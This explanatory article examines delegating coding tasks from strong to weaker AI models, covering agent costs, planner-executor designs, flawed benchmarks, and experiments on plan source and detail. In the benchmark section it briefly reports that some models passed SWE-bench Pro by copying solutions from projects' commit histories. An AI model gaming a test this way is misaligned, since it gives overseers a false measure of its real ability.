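# Delegating software tasks to a weaker AI model: how far it can get, and how plan detail affects reliability

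## What does it mean to delegate a software task to a weaker model?

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce text, and companies sell them in several strengths at very different prices. Delegating a software task to a weaker model means having a strong, expensive model decide what to do and a weaker, cheaper one do much of the reading, editing and testing. This is worthwhile only if the weaker model, which would often fail at the whole task, succeeds at its part once the stronger model has planned the work. Most of the controlled experiments on how often it succeeds, and what that depends on, date from 2025 and 2026.

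### How a coding agent works, and why every step costs money

A model cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An ordinary program called a *harness* (some papers say *scaffold*) does this for it. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a file viewer, an editor and a command line. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends the whole text back. This repeats until a reply from the model marks the task as finished. The model, harness and loop together make up a *coding agent*.

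The accumulated text is the *context*, and the model reads all of it at every step because it retains nothing from one call to the next. Providers charge by the *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) lists prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the strong model in its main experiments, of $2 per million tokens of new input, 10 cents per million tokens of input that the provider recently processed and cached, and $10 per million tokens of output. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens after each step. At the hundredth step its context holds 109,000 tokens, and the model has read 5.95 million tokens in total. At those prices, reading each token for the first time costs about 22 cents, while re-reading costs about 58 cents, even though cached input is priced at a twentieth of the rate for new input. The total grows faster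 than the number of steps, so doubling the run to 200 steps more than triples the tokens read, to 21.9 million.

Real runs show the same pattern. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming tasks and found that a task used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In a cost breakdown for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached context was the largest item in every phase of the work. About 30 per cent of its steps went into searching and reading code, and another third into editing and debugging. Gu and Lin suspect that finding the relevant code, reproducing bugs and running tests mostly don't need a top model, which is the economic case for delegation.

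### Planner, executor and the decisions between them

The *planner* is the model that decides what to do and writes the plan. The *executor* carries the plan out by reading files, editing code and running commands. In delegation the planner is usually the stronger model, but the definitions don't require this, and experimenters sometimes let a model plan for itself as a comparison.

Suppose a company runs a job queue, a program that holds pieces of work, such as sending an invoice or charging a card, and passes them to worker processes. Jobs sometimes fail because a network connection drops, and the queue currently doesn't retry them. The company gives the agent a one-line request to retry failed jobs, up to a limit.

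The request leaves several decisions open, even though it looks mechanical. One is whether the count of attempts should survive a restart. It will if the database stores it with the job, but if a worker keeps it in memory, a restart erases it and a job that can't succeed gets a new set of tries. Another is whether a limit of three means three attempts in total or three retries after the first attempt. It also may not be safe to run a job twice. A worker can charge a customer's card and then crash before it records the success. The queue then lists the job as failed, and a retry charges the card again.

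A specification or a plan can settle such questions. A *specification* states what the finished software must do: a job runs at most three times in total, the count survives a restart, and a job that is unsafe to repeat goes to a person after its first failure. A *plan* lists the steps of the work: add a column for attempts to the jobs table, increment it in the function that handles failures, and put the job back in the queue if the count is below three. *Plan detail* is how much either document decides in advance, from just a one-line goal to the exact edits.

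A detailed plan can still leave a decision open. The three steps above name a table and a function, but they do not cover a job that kills its worker. When that happens, the function that handles failures never runs and the count never rises, so a queue that reissues the jobs of dead workers will hand out the same job forever. The executor could raise the count before each job starts, or it could have the queue count dead workers separately. Choosing between workable solutions like these when the instructions do not settle the choice is *design judgement*.

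Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, offers a rough test: a step calls for such judgement if nobody can write the check for its result before it runs. Mane, a software engineer who runs agents on three tiers of model, gives the example of an instruction to update a configuration file "to match". The task seems clerical, but when two values disagree, the executor has to know which one the author intended. The cheap model confidently picks one, and every later step relies on it. This is one practitioner's experience rather than an experiment, but the retry job is a similar case.

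How much judgement an executor can safely exercise presumably depends on how capable it is, and how much a plan helps it presumably depends on how much more capable the planner is. The *capability gap* measures that difference as the planner's success rate minus the executor's when each does the whole task alone under the same conditions. Gu and Lin worked with a wide gap. On a hard set of tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 29 of 50 by itself (58 per cent), while Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for a single workstation graphics card, solved 5 of 30 (about 17 per cent). The comparison is inexact because the numbers of tasks differ. The conditions need to match because the harness also affects the score. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran one 30-billion-parameter model without a plan in three harnesses on the same benchmark, and it solved 35.4, 42.8 and 46.0 per cent of the tasks.

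### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, *plan once, then execute*, the planner writes a plan and takes no further part. Thangarajah and colleagues tested a nearly pure form of this. A stronger model explored the code without changing anything and wrote a plan, which the weaker model was then told to follow. For the job queue, the planner has to foresee the dying worker, since the executor can't ask it questions later.

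An early version of this kind of delegation appeared in September 2024 in Aider, an open-source programming tool for the terminal. Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) explains that the main motive was a formatting problem rather than price. OpenAI's o1 models reasoned well but often failed to write their edits in a format the tool could apply. Aider therefore let an "architect" model describe the solution in any form and had a second "editor" model turn the description into edits. On Aider's own benchmark, o1-preview alone scored 79.7 per cent and the smaller o1-mini alone scored 61.1, while the pair, with o1-preview as architect, scored 85.0. The pair used a different edit format from the solo runs, which may account for part of the gain. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each gained between three and four points in an unchanged format by acting as their own editor,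 so some of the benefit came from splitting the work into two steps, whichever model did the second. The editor also had almost nothing to decide, since it only converted a finished solution into edits.

Current tools offer the split as a setting, and cost is now a large part of its appeal. Claude Code and OpenCode, two widely used coding agents, both have a planning phase before they change any code. The Spanish technology site Xataka describes a Claude Code option called *opusplan*, which uses Anthropic's larger model Opus for planning and the cheaper Sonnet for writing the code.

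In another arrangement, *a strong lead hands out subtasks* and stays in charge throughout. Each subtask goes to a *subagent*, a separate model session with its own context. The full text the subagent receives for that subtask is its *brief*. Gu and Lin built their system this way. Their weaker models search the code, run tests and send back a short report, which keeps most of what they read out of the more expensive model's context. For example, the lead might send a subagent to find every place where the queue records a failure, and then write the retry code itself. The weaker model in such a system does small supporting tasks and receives little of the design.

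The roles can also be reversed, with a weak executor consulting a strong adviser. The weaker model runs the loop, makes the edits, and sends a question when it is unsure, such as whether a payment job may run twice. Only the question and the answer pass between the two, so the stronger model has little to read. The weakness is that the executor must recognise when it needs advice, and a model that overlooks the risk of charging a customer twice will not send a question about it.

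Finally, *a weak model can attempt the whole task first* and escalate it if it fails, an arrangement researchers call a *cascade*. *Escalation* means returning a piece of work, or a question about it, from the executor to the stronger model. A cascade needs no plan, but it needs a way to recognise failure, usually tests. It also needs a weak model that can solve a fair share of tasks unaided, and Gu and Lin object that a very small model rarely can. A *router*, which picks one model per task in advance, is similar but involves no delegation, because the chosen model does everything.

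Products mix these approaches. Google's Antigravity, for example, starts with a plan and escalates if needed. According to Xataka, its orchestrator has one of the larger Gemini 4 models work out a strategy and the smaller Hydrogen carry it out, and Hydrogen hands control back when it gets stuck.

### What the benchmarks measure

Experimenters compare such arrangements by their *solve rate*, the share of tasks whose final code passes the benchmark's hidden tests, on one attempt unless stated otherwise. Papers also call this "resolved" or "pass@1". The measure gives no partial credit, and it doesn't account for how well the code is written. It is also noisy on small samples. At a true rate of 58 per cent, the standard error is about seven percentage points on 50 tasks and about two on 500.

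Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the tasks work. The model receives the text of an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved, and the code as it stood before the fix. Without seeing the tests, the model must write a change that passes the ones the old code failed and doesn't break the ones it passed.

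Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a harder successor built on the same principle, with more varied tasks and code that models were less likely to have seen. Its public part has 731 tasks. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 as having 89 hand-made command-line tasks, such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems, each with its own isolated environment and tests. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks across 91 active projects in five programming languages. Its makers wrote every task from scratch, according to the research group Epoch AI.

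OpenAI audited the first two of these benchmarks in 2026 and found problems in both. In February it reported on 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of them. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, but at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are defective. The most common flaw was a test that required some detail of the original solution. For example, one task from the Python tool Pylint requires a change to the tool's diagrams. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

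The second finding was evidence that models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI had one model probe three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for knowledge of the tasks, and each could reproduce details of some original fixes. The probing model had the answers and up to 15 turns to draw them out, so the exercise shows that the models have this knowledge but is weaker evidence of how often they recall it in ordinary work. In at least one case, GPT-5.2 recalled such a detail without being probed. While working on a task from the web framework Django, it recalled a parameter called `edit_only`, which the tests require but the issue does not explicitly ask for.

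OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken. A review assisted by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. Some tests were too strict, others were so thin that an incomplete fix passes, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out what the tests require. The best models had by then scored 80.3 per cent, more than the share of sound tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already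 dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Prior exposure is the more serious of these faults for experiments on delegation, because it can make planning appear to help when it doesn't. A test that rejects every reasonable answer lowers the solve rate both with and without a plan, so it mostly makes the effect of planning look smaller than it is. Suppose GPT-5.2 had been the planner on the Django task. Its plan could have told the executor to add a parameter called `edit_only`, and a weaker model that had never seen the fix would have passed a test it had little chance of passing alone. The experimenter would have attributed the success to good planning. A remembered name helps most on tasks whose tests require a name that the issue leaves out.

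Thangarajah and colleagues ran their planning experiment on SWE-bench Verified, and one of their planners was Claude Opus 4.5, from which OpenAI had extracted a fix. A planner could therefore have passed on a remembered solution. Their results do not show that this happened, but the design cannot rule it out, and their discussion of threats to validity does not address it. DeepSWE protects better against this problem. A planner may well know the public projects that DeepSWE's tasks draw on, but the benchmark's makers never submitted their solutions to those projects, and they wrote the checks to test behaviour rather than a particular implementation.

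## How much does a stronger model's plan help a weaker executor?

The most direct evidence on software comes from an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues that varied only the source of the plan. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It worked in one version of Claude Code on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with at most 100 turns per task. It solved 42.8 per cent of the tasks with no plan and 57.8 per cent with plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of 75 tasks. The plans almost certainly helped, but it is less clear what in them helped and whether they would help as much in another set-up.

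### The plan-source experiment

In the first condition, the executor received only the text of the issue and a request to resolve it. In the second, it wrote its own plan of at most eight steps, without changing any code, and then followed it. In the third, it followed a plan from one of three stronger models: Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger relative of the executor. By default, Claude Code can pass quick internal jobs, such as file retrieval, to a lighter model, so Thangarajah and colleagues tested each Claude planner twice, once with that default and once with every internal call fixed to the named model.

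| Source of the plan | Solve rate (%) | Tasks solved, of 500 | Gain over no plan (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 | 214 | – |
| The executor itself | 48.2 | 241 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 | 246 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, fixed | 54.2 | 271 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, default | 56.0 | 280 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed | 57.8 | 289 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 57.8 | 289 | 15.0 |

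The executor gained 5.4 of the 15 points by writing its own plan, so more than a third of the gain did not need a stronger model. Compared with the executor's own plans, Sonnet's plans added 9.6 points, Opus's added 6.0 to 7.8, and Qwen3-Coder-480B's added one point, or five tasks. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that plan quality rises with the planner's capability. The larger Qwen model's result is weak evidence for this, because a gain of five tasks could easily be chance. Opus's plans also helped less than Sonnet's, although Opus is the more capable of the two models.

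The difference between two independent scores on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3.1 points here. The gain from Sonnet's plans is almost five times that when compared with no plan, and about three times that when compared with the executor's own plans. The 5.4-point gain from self-planning is less certain on its own. However, the same executor also gained from its own plans in two other harnesses, by 1.4 points in OpenCode and 1.8 in the minimal mini-swe-agent, so the effect is probably real but usually smaller.

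Writing its own plan may help a weak model by keeping it from giving up early, even if the plan contains nothing the model didn't already know. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified with and without a planning tool. The tool held a list of steps that the model wrote and updated, and the harness showed the list again at every turn. The weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, scored 13.6 per cent without the tool and 25.2 per cent with it. The share of its runs that ended while it was still looking for the relevant code fell from 58 to 10 per cent. The three stronger models scored between 0.4 and 2.6 points lower with the tool, differences too small to count as losses.

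### What share of the gap does a plan close?

A gain of 15 points means more if the planner itself would have solved 60 per cent of the tasks than if it would have solved 90. The *share of the gap closed* takes this into account:

share closed = (executor with plan − executor alone) ÷ (planner alone − executor alone)

A share of zero means the plan made no difference, and a share of 100 per cent means the executor with the plan did as well as the planner would have done alone.

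Thangarajah and colleagues do not report what their planners score alone in Claude Code, so the share of the gap between executor and planner that the plans closed can only be estimated roughly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores between 73.2 and 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus in four harnesses, in a row that combines version 4.5 with the older version 4. On those figures, Opus's plans closed between 30 and 43 per cent of the gap. If Sonnet 4.5 would solve between 70 and 80 per cent alone, which is plausible for a model of its generation, its plans closed between 40 and 55 per cent. The plans therefore gave the weaker model roughly half of the stronger model's advantage, or less.

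This measure can mislead when the gap between planner and executor is narrow, because the benefit of planning at all can look like the benefit of a better planner. The larger Qwen model is an example. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope when a user edits the code as they work, reports that the model scored 57.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified without such edits, averaged over three runs in a different harness. Based on that score, its plans would have closed 44 per cent of the gap between it and the executor, a share comparable to Sonnet's. But the executor's own plans closed 38 per cent of the same gap.

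*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner figures for a simpler kind of programming. It tested planners and executors alone and in pairs under the same conditions. One of its benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, supplied 175 self-contained problems, each requiring a complete short program. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, in words and without code, and every executor paired with that planner received the same three. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, the best planner in the study, solved 65.7 per cent of the problems when it wrote the programs directly. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores in the other columns.

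| Executor | Alone (%) | With GPT-5.6-Sol's plans (%) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 44.8 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3 | 52.0 | 61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 50.1 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.0 | 55.2 | 72 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.6 | 56.6 | 72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.9 | 68.0 | 112 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.3 | 71.1 | 172 |

The three Gemma models differ mainly in size, and the share of the gap closed rises from 15 per cent for the smallest to 61 per cent for the largest. Although the smallest had the most room to improve, it gained the least, presumably because it couldn't turn a correct plan into a correct program. A wide capability gap leaves a lot of room for a plan to help, but it can also mean the executor is too weak to use one.

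The shares above 100 per cent can be misleading. Qwen3.8-27B started only 7.4 points behind the planner, so even a modest gain is a large share of that gap. GPT-5.6-Sol also scored slightly better, 66.9 per cent, when it followed its own plans. With 175 problems, the remaining four-point difference between the two models could be due to chance. It is safer to say that the smaller model matched the larger one when both had the same plans.

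These shares probably overstate what a plan does in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues switched off the optional "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so the plan supplied reasoning that the executor had no chance to do itself. The executor also had no tools and couldn't run and correct its program. The problems date from January to April 2025, long enough before GPT-5.6-Sol that the planner's training data may have included some solutions. Repairing a large project is also different because, even with a good plan, the executor must read unfamiliar code, make edits that fit it and interpret failing tests.

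### What does the plan supply?

Some of the improvement over the no-plan condition may come from extra exploration. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before execution began, whereas an executor without a plan had to explore within its 100 turns. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the improvement "solely to plan quality" because the executor, harness and benchmark never changed. They point out that the planner's exploration doesn't add attempts at a repair, but it does add information, so their claim is too strong for this comparison.

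The self-plan condition partly answers the objection. The executor had the same 500 turns when it planned for itself, so the further 9.6 points from Sonnet's plans can't come from a larger turn allowance. They may still come from better searching, because a plan that names the right file and function removes the part of the job where the Nemotron model often stopped. Sonnet may have supplied a better idea for the repair, or little more than the location of the code to change. Giving the executor only the file and function names from Sonnet's plans could separate these explanations, but Thangarajah and colleagues didn't test this.

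Delegating saves less money when the planner has already located the fault, because it has done much of the searching and reading at the higher price. Readers shouldn't expect the same gain from a strong model that plans from the issue text without opening the code. The plans may also have included fixes the planner had memorized in training, the risk that OpenAI's audit exposed.

A second experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues, designed to test whether the weaker model could learn to plan for itself, also bears on both points. They had GLM-4.7, an open model from Z.ai, plan and then resolve issues in Claude Code. The issues came from a collection whose makers had removed any overlap with SWE-bench Verified. They kept the 576 runs that produced a correct repair and used them for *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a small, specialised set of examples. They trained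 one version of the executor on only the planning phases and another on both planning and execution. The table compares solve rates for the version trained on both with those of the original model.

| Harness | Original, no plan (%) | Original, own plan (%) | Fine-tuned, no plan (%) | Fine-tuned, own plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, as in training | 42.8 | 48.2 | 52.8 | 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
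| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

In Claude Code, the fine-tuned model solved 55.8 per cent of tasks with its own plans, ten fewer tasks than the original model solved with Sonnet's plans. No frontier model had helped it, and its training examples did not contain the benchmark's fixes. The version trained only on planning phases solved nearly as many, 53.8 per cent, with no plan. So most of a 15-point improvement was possible without telling the executor where the fault was or how to repair it. This makes it less likely that remembered fixes explain the whole effect, though Sonnet's plans may have helped for a different reason than the training did.

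It also suggests that the original model was at a disadvantage in Claude Code. Fine-tuning raised its unplanned score by 10.0 points there, but by only 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, the last of which is well within chance. Thangarajah and colleagues read the gains in all three as a planning skill that transfers between harnesses, but the sizes suggest that much of what the model learned was how to work in Claude Code. If so, Sonnet's plans may have helped partly by making up for the original model's unfamiliarity with Claude Code. Thangarajah and colleagues tested outside planners only in that harness, and an executor already familiar with its harness might gain less than 15 points.

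Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge a further gap in the fine-tuning evidence. They trained every version of the model on successful runs, with no comparison version trained on execution without planning, so some of the gain may come from training on good work of any kind.

### Does a weak executor need a planner that suits it?

Sonnet's plans worked better than Opus's, even though Opus is the stronger model. Thangarajah and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Opus may write plans that require more reasoning than a 30-billion-parameter executor can do, while Sonnet spells out its steps. Or Sonnet's writing style may suit Claude Code, which most people use with Sonnet-class models. They conclude that a planner matched to its executor can beat a stronger planner that is poorly matched.

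The difference is too small to support that lesson. Sonnet led Opus by 3.6 points in the fixed setting and 1.8 in the default one, and Opus's two runs differed by 1.8. Because all the runs cover the same tasks, the comparison is more precise than one between unrelated samples, but its exact precision depends on how many tasks succeeded with only one planner's plans. Thangarajah and colleagues report only the totals, not this number. If it were 100, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and even the larger lead would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. They also didn't compare the texts of the plans, so there is no direct evidence that Sonnet's were more explicit.

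Even if Sonnet's lead were secure, it would not show that Sonnet's plans suit this executor in particular, because Sonnet might write better plans for every executor. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to see whether the ranking of planners changes from one executor to another, and Thangarajah and colleagues tested only one executor. Wang and colleagues sorted their models into five groups, four by size and one of advanced models, and tried every pairing within each group on two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Code2Bench (217 Python functions). In nine of the ten comparisons, one for each group on each benchmark, the same planner was best for every executor in the group.

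A model's own solve rate, however, is an unreliable guide to how useful its plans are. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 65.1 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems alone, almost exactly as many as GPT-5.6-Sol, yet Qwen3-4B solved 41.0 per cent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's plans and 50.1 per cent with GPT-5.6-Sol's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored more than 11 points lower than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when working alone, but its plans helped Qwen3-4B slightly more. Sonnet could therefore outdo Opus as a planner without being especially suited to planning for weak executors.

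There is weak evidence that good plans can be a poor match for the very smallest models. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma-3-4B did slightly better with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plans than with GPT-5.6-Sol's (28.0 against 26.1 per cent), whereas the 12-billion-parameter model in the same family did clearly better with GPT-5.6-Sol's. On Code2Bench, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with GPT-5.6-Sol's plans than with any of the other three sets. These reversals amount to a few tasks each, and the executors are much smaller than Qwen3-Coder-30B. Still, the results are consistent with good plans sometimes being too demanding for a weak model to follow.

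Firmer evidence that the form of a plan matters to a weak executor comes from outside software. *PLAN-AND-PATCH* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two plan formats in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. One format marked off each step with formal tags, and the other used numbered prose. With plans from one of the planners tested, Qwen3-8B completed 44.0 per cent of the chores in the tagged format and 61.9 per cent in prose, while Claude Sonnet 5 completed about 96 per cent in either. The researchers retrained the planner for each format, so the content of the plans may also have changed slightly.

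### Same plan, different executor

In the same household experiment, Qwen3-8B and Sonnet 5 received the same stored text within each format, but their scores on the tagged plans differed by 52 points. On TextCraft, a crafting game that Kumar and colleagues also used, Qwen scored 63.0 per cent and Sonnet 94.0 per cent. Most of the plans were evidently good enough for a strong executor to reach the goal. But Sonnet may have corrected mistakes in the plans as it went, or have been able to do the chores unaided. Without a score for Sonnet working alone, we can't tell how much the plans helped it.

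A weaker executor can fail at a step that seems trivial for the planner, even when that step appears in a working plan. Kumar and colleagues identified the step where the run broke down in 106 of Qwen3-8B's failed household runs. In 103 of them, that step also appeared in a plan they had already verified, and in 89 it was an instruction to pick something up. Some of these runs probably went wrong earlier, since a correct step fails if a previous one has sent the agent to the wrong place.

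By contrast, the planner influenced the result more than the executor did in *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of planner-executor pairs on tasks that involve calling software tools. A better executor couldn't make up for a weak planner. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, for instance, the pair succeeded only about 30 per cent of the time, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. This probably differs from the household results because the two Gemini executors were fairly similar, while Kumar and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with a frontier one.

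Wang and colleagues varied both the planner and the executor on programming problems and found that both affected the solve rate. On LiveCodeBench, with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol, the solve rate ranged from 26.1 per cent with Gemma-3-4B as executor to 73.0 per cent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With Qwen3-4B as executor, it ranged from 21.5 per cent with plans from Ministral-3-3B to 50.1 per cent with plans from GPT-5.6-Sol. Qwen3-4B did worse with Ministral-3-3B's plans than with no plan at all. Plans could also lower a stronger executor's solve rate. Qwen3.8-27B fell from 58.3 per cent alone to 50.9 per cent with plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B.

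## How detailed should the plan be?

None of the planning experiments described so far varied how detailed the plan was. Thangarajah and colleagues changed the model that wrote the plan, and Wang and colleagues gave every planner the same template for a short numbered list of steps without code. The evidence about detail comes mostly from experiments that shorten specifications and bug reports. These suggest that an executor can usually recover a missing detail by taking more steps if the detail is somewhere in the existing code. Otherwise, the executor has to guess, and more of its work fails.

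### One request at three levels of detail

The original request from the job queue example can serve as the least detailed plan:

```
Retry failed jobs, up to a limit.
```

The planner can write this without opening the code. The executor has to find where the queue records a failure, choose the limit, and answer the questions about counting and repeating jobs that the request leaves open.

A fuller version fixes the interface (the functions that other code relies on), the stored state and some *acceptance cases*, which are concrete examples of input and required result that the finished code must satisfy:

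```
Goal: the queue retries failed jobs, up to a limit.

Interface: fail_job(job, error) keeps its name and arguments.

The jobs table needs a new whole-number column, "attempts", that starts at 0. It goes up by one when a worker takes a job, not when the job fails. The existing column "repeatable" marks jobs that are safe to run twice.

Acceptance cases:
1. A repeatable job always fails. It runs three times in total, and
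   its status is then "failed".
2. A repeatable job has failed twice when the queue restarts. It
   runs once more.
3. A repeatable job kills its worker every time. It also runs three
   times, and its status is then "failed".
4. A job that is not repeatable fails. It does not run again, and
   its status is "needs review".
```

This settles every decision that the one-line request left open, including what happens when a worker dies before it can report a failure. The executor still has to find the code that hands out jobs, records failures and reissues dead workers' jobs, and then work out the changes. The planner has to read enough code to find `fail_job` and `repeatable`, and it has to anticipate that a worker might die.

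The most detailed version lists the exact edits, file by file:

```
migrations/014_attempts.sql (new file)
  ALTER TABLE jobs ADD COLUMN attempts INTEGER NOT NULL DEFAULT 0;

queue/claim.py, in claim_job
  after:    job.status = "running"
  add:      job.attempts += 1

queue/failures.py, in fail_job
  replace:  job.status = "failed"
  with:     if not job.repeatable:
                job.status = "needs review"
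            elif job.attempts < 3:
                job.status = "queued"
            else:
                job.status = "failed"

queue/dead_workers.py, in reissue_jobs
  replace:  job.status = "queued"
  with:     fail_job(job, "worker died")
```

The executor now only has to copy, because the planner has already done most of the task by finding every place that needs a change and writing the code. But the planner did this without running anything. The last edit calls `fail_job` in a file that may not import it. If the import is missing, the program will hit an error the first time a worker dies, and an executor that only copies won't fix the mistake.

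The text of a plan costs very little. At the $10 per million output tokens that Gu and Lin list for GPT-6.1-Sol, a 1,000-token plan costs one cent. The expense comes from the reading and reasoning the planner has to do first, and it grows with the number of decisions the planner makes, regardless of the plan's length.

Exact edits can be shorter than a specification. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, wrote both for five real repairs. On four of them, the exact edits took 173 to 295 tokens and the full specification 563 to 938. The executor's run cost 5 to 19 per cent as much with the edits as with the specification. But Smékal took the edits from the benchmark's known solutions, so no planner had to spend tokens finding them. Smékal also told the executor to skip any checking.

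### What an executor loses when the specification shrinks

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) removed detail from a specification in stages. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python *class*, which combines stored data with the functions, called *methods*, that work on it. The fullest specification described every method in prose, named the data structures and gave worked examples. The barest gave only the methods' *signatures* (their names and parameters). Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each class once as a single agent and once as two agents that each wrote half the methods. Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment on 50 tasks with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the average share of tests passed, which, unlike a solve rate, gives a partly correct class some credit.

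| Specification | Sonnet, one agent (%) | Haiku, one agent (%) | Sonnet, two agents (%) | Haiku, two agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6 | 86.6 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| Full descriptions, no examples | 77.8 | 75.5 | 43.0 | 36.7 |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0 | 66.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| Signatures only | 55.8 | 55.2 | 24.6 | 25.4 |

A single Sonnet agent's score fell 32.8 points between the fullest and barest specifications, in three roughly equal steps. The first step removed only the examples. The prose still described the edge cases and data structures, yet the score fell by almost 11 points.

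Some of the later losses were unavoidable. For example, one class stores students' grades, and its full description specifies that `get_top_student` returns the student's name. An agent that sees only the signature can't tell whether to return a name, a number or the whole record. The tests accept only the name, so even a very good programmer would often fail.

The two-agent scores are about 30 points lower at every level, but Chacón Sartori designed the experiment to provoke clashes. One agent had instructions to store collections as lists and the other as dictionaries, which look items up by a key. Neither could see the *constructor*, the method that sets up the stored data, although the single agent could. The methods alternated between the two agents, so most classes depended on both agents' choices. The gap is therefore a poor estimate of how far scores would drop with ordinary subagents.

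A follow-up experiment on 50 tasks separated some of these effects. Averaged over the four levels, one agent that could see the constructor passed 72.3 per cent of tests, and two agents that couldn't see it passed 41.2 per cent. When the two agents could see it, they passed 56.6 per cent, which closed about half of the gap. Chacón Sartori attributes the rest to the agents working independently, but they still had opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries. The experiment didn't test two agents without those instructions, who might have lost much less.

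The least detailed level may also have contained less detail than the description of the experiment indicates. In the one example the paper prints in full, the signature is `add_student(name, grade, major)`, but the first agent wrote `add_student(student_id, name)` in a class called `Unknown`. The agent either ignored the signature and class name or never received them. If it never received them, the low two-agent scores at that level are partly due to a fault in the instructions.

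### Finding and repairing the clashes

Chacón Sartori also tested a *conflict detector*, a program that compares the two agents' code before anyone runs it. It can detect, for example, that one agent stores `students` as a list and the other as a dictionary. It uses no model, so it costs almost nothing. With signatures only, 43 of the 51 classes failed, meaning they passed fewer than half their tests. The detector flagged 29 of these and missed 14. It flagged only one class that hadn't failed, but flagging every class would still have been right 84 per cent of the time. With the fullest specification, it flagged 23 classes, of which only 10 had failed.

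In another experiment with 53 tasks, a third agent had to combine the two conflicting drafts. It passed 52.7 per cent of the tests when it had only the signatures and 88.9 per cent when it had the full specification. Adding the detector's report made no difference with only the signatures and lowered the score to 82.3 per cent with the full specification.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the full specification is enough to recover from the clash. The final score supports this, but the third agent may have rewritten each class without using the drafts, since a single agent that started from scratch with the full specification scored 88.3 per cent. Planners therefore have a reason to settle the shared data structures before dividing the work, because repairing a clash afterwards may mean writing the same code twice.

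### The effect of detail on a real repository

Smékal found that detail mattered much less when an agent repaired existing projects. The experiment used only five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but it included 2,700 runs. Kimi K3, an open model, attempted each task 15 times for every combination of 12 descriptions and three levels of *thinking effort*, a setting that controls how much the model reasons as it works. The full specification had eight sections, including acceptance cases, edge cases, requirements, assumptions and a *user story*, which describes who needs the change and why. Nine descriptions left out one section or most of them. The other two were for comparison, and one contained only the exact edits while the other contained only the output of the failing tests.

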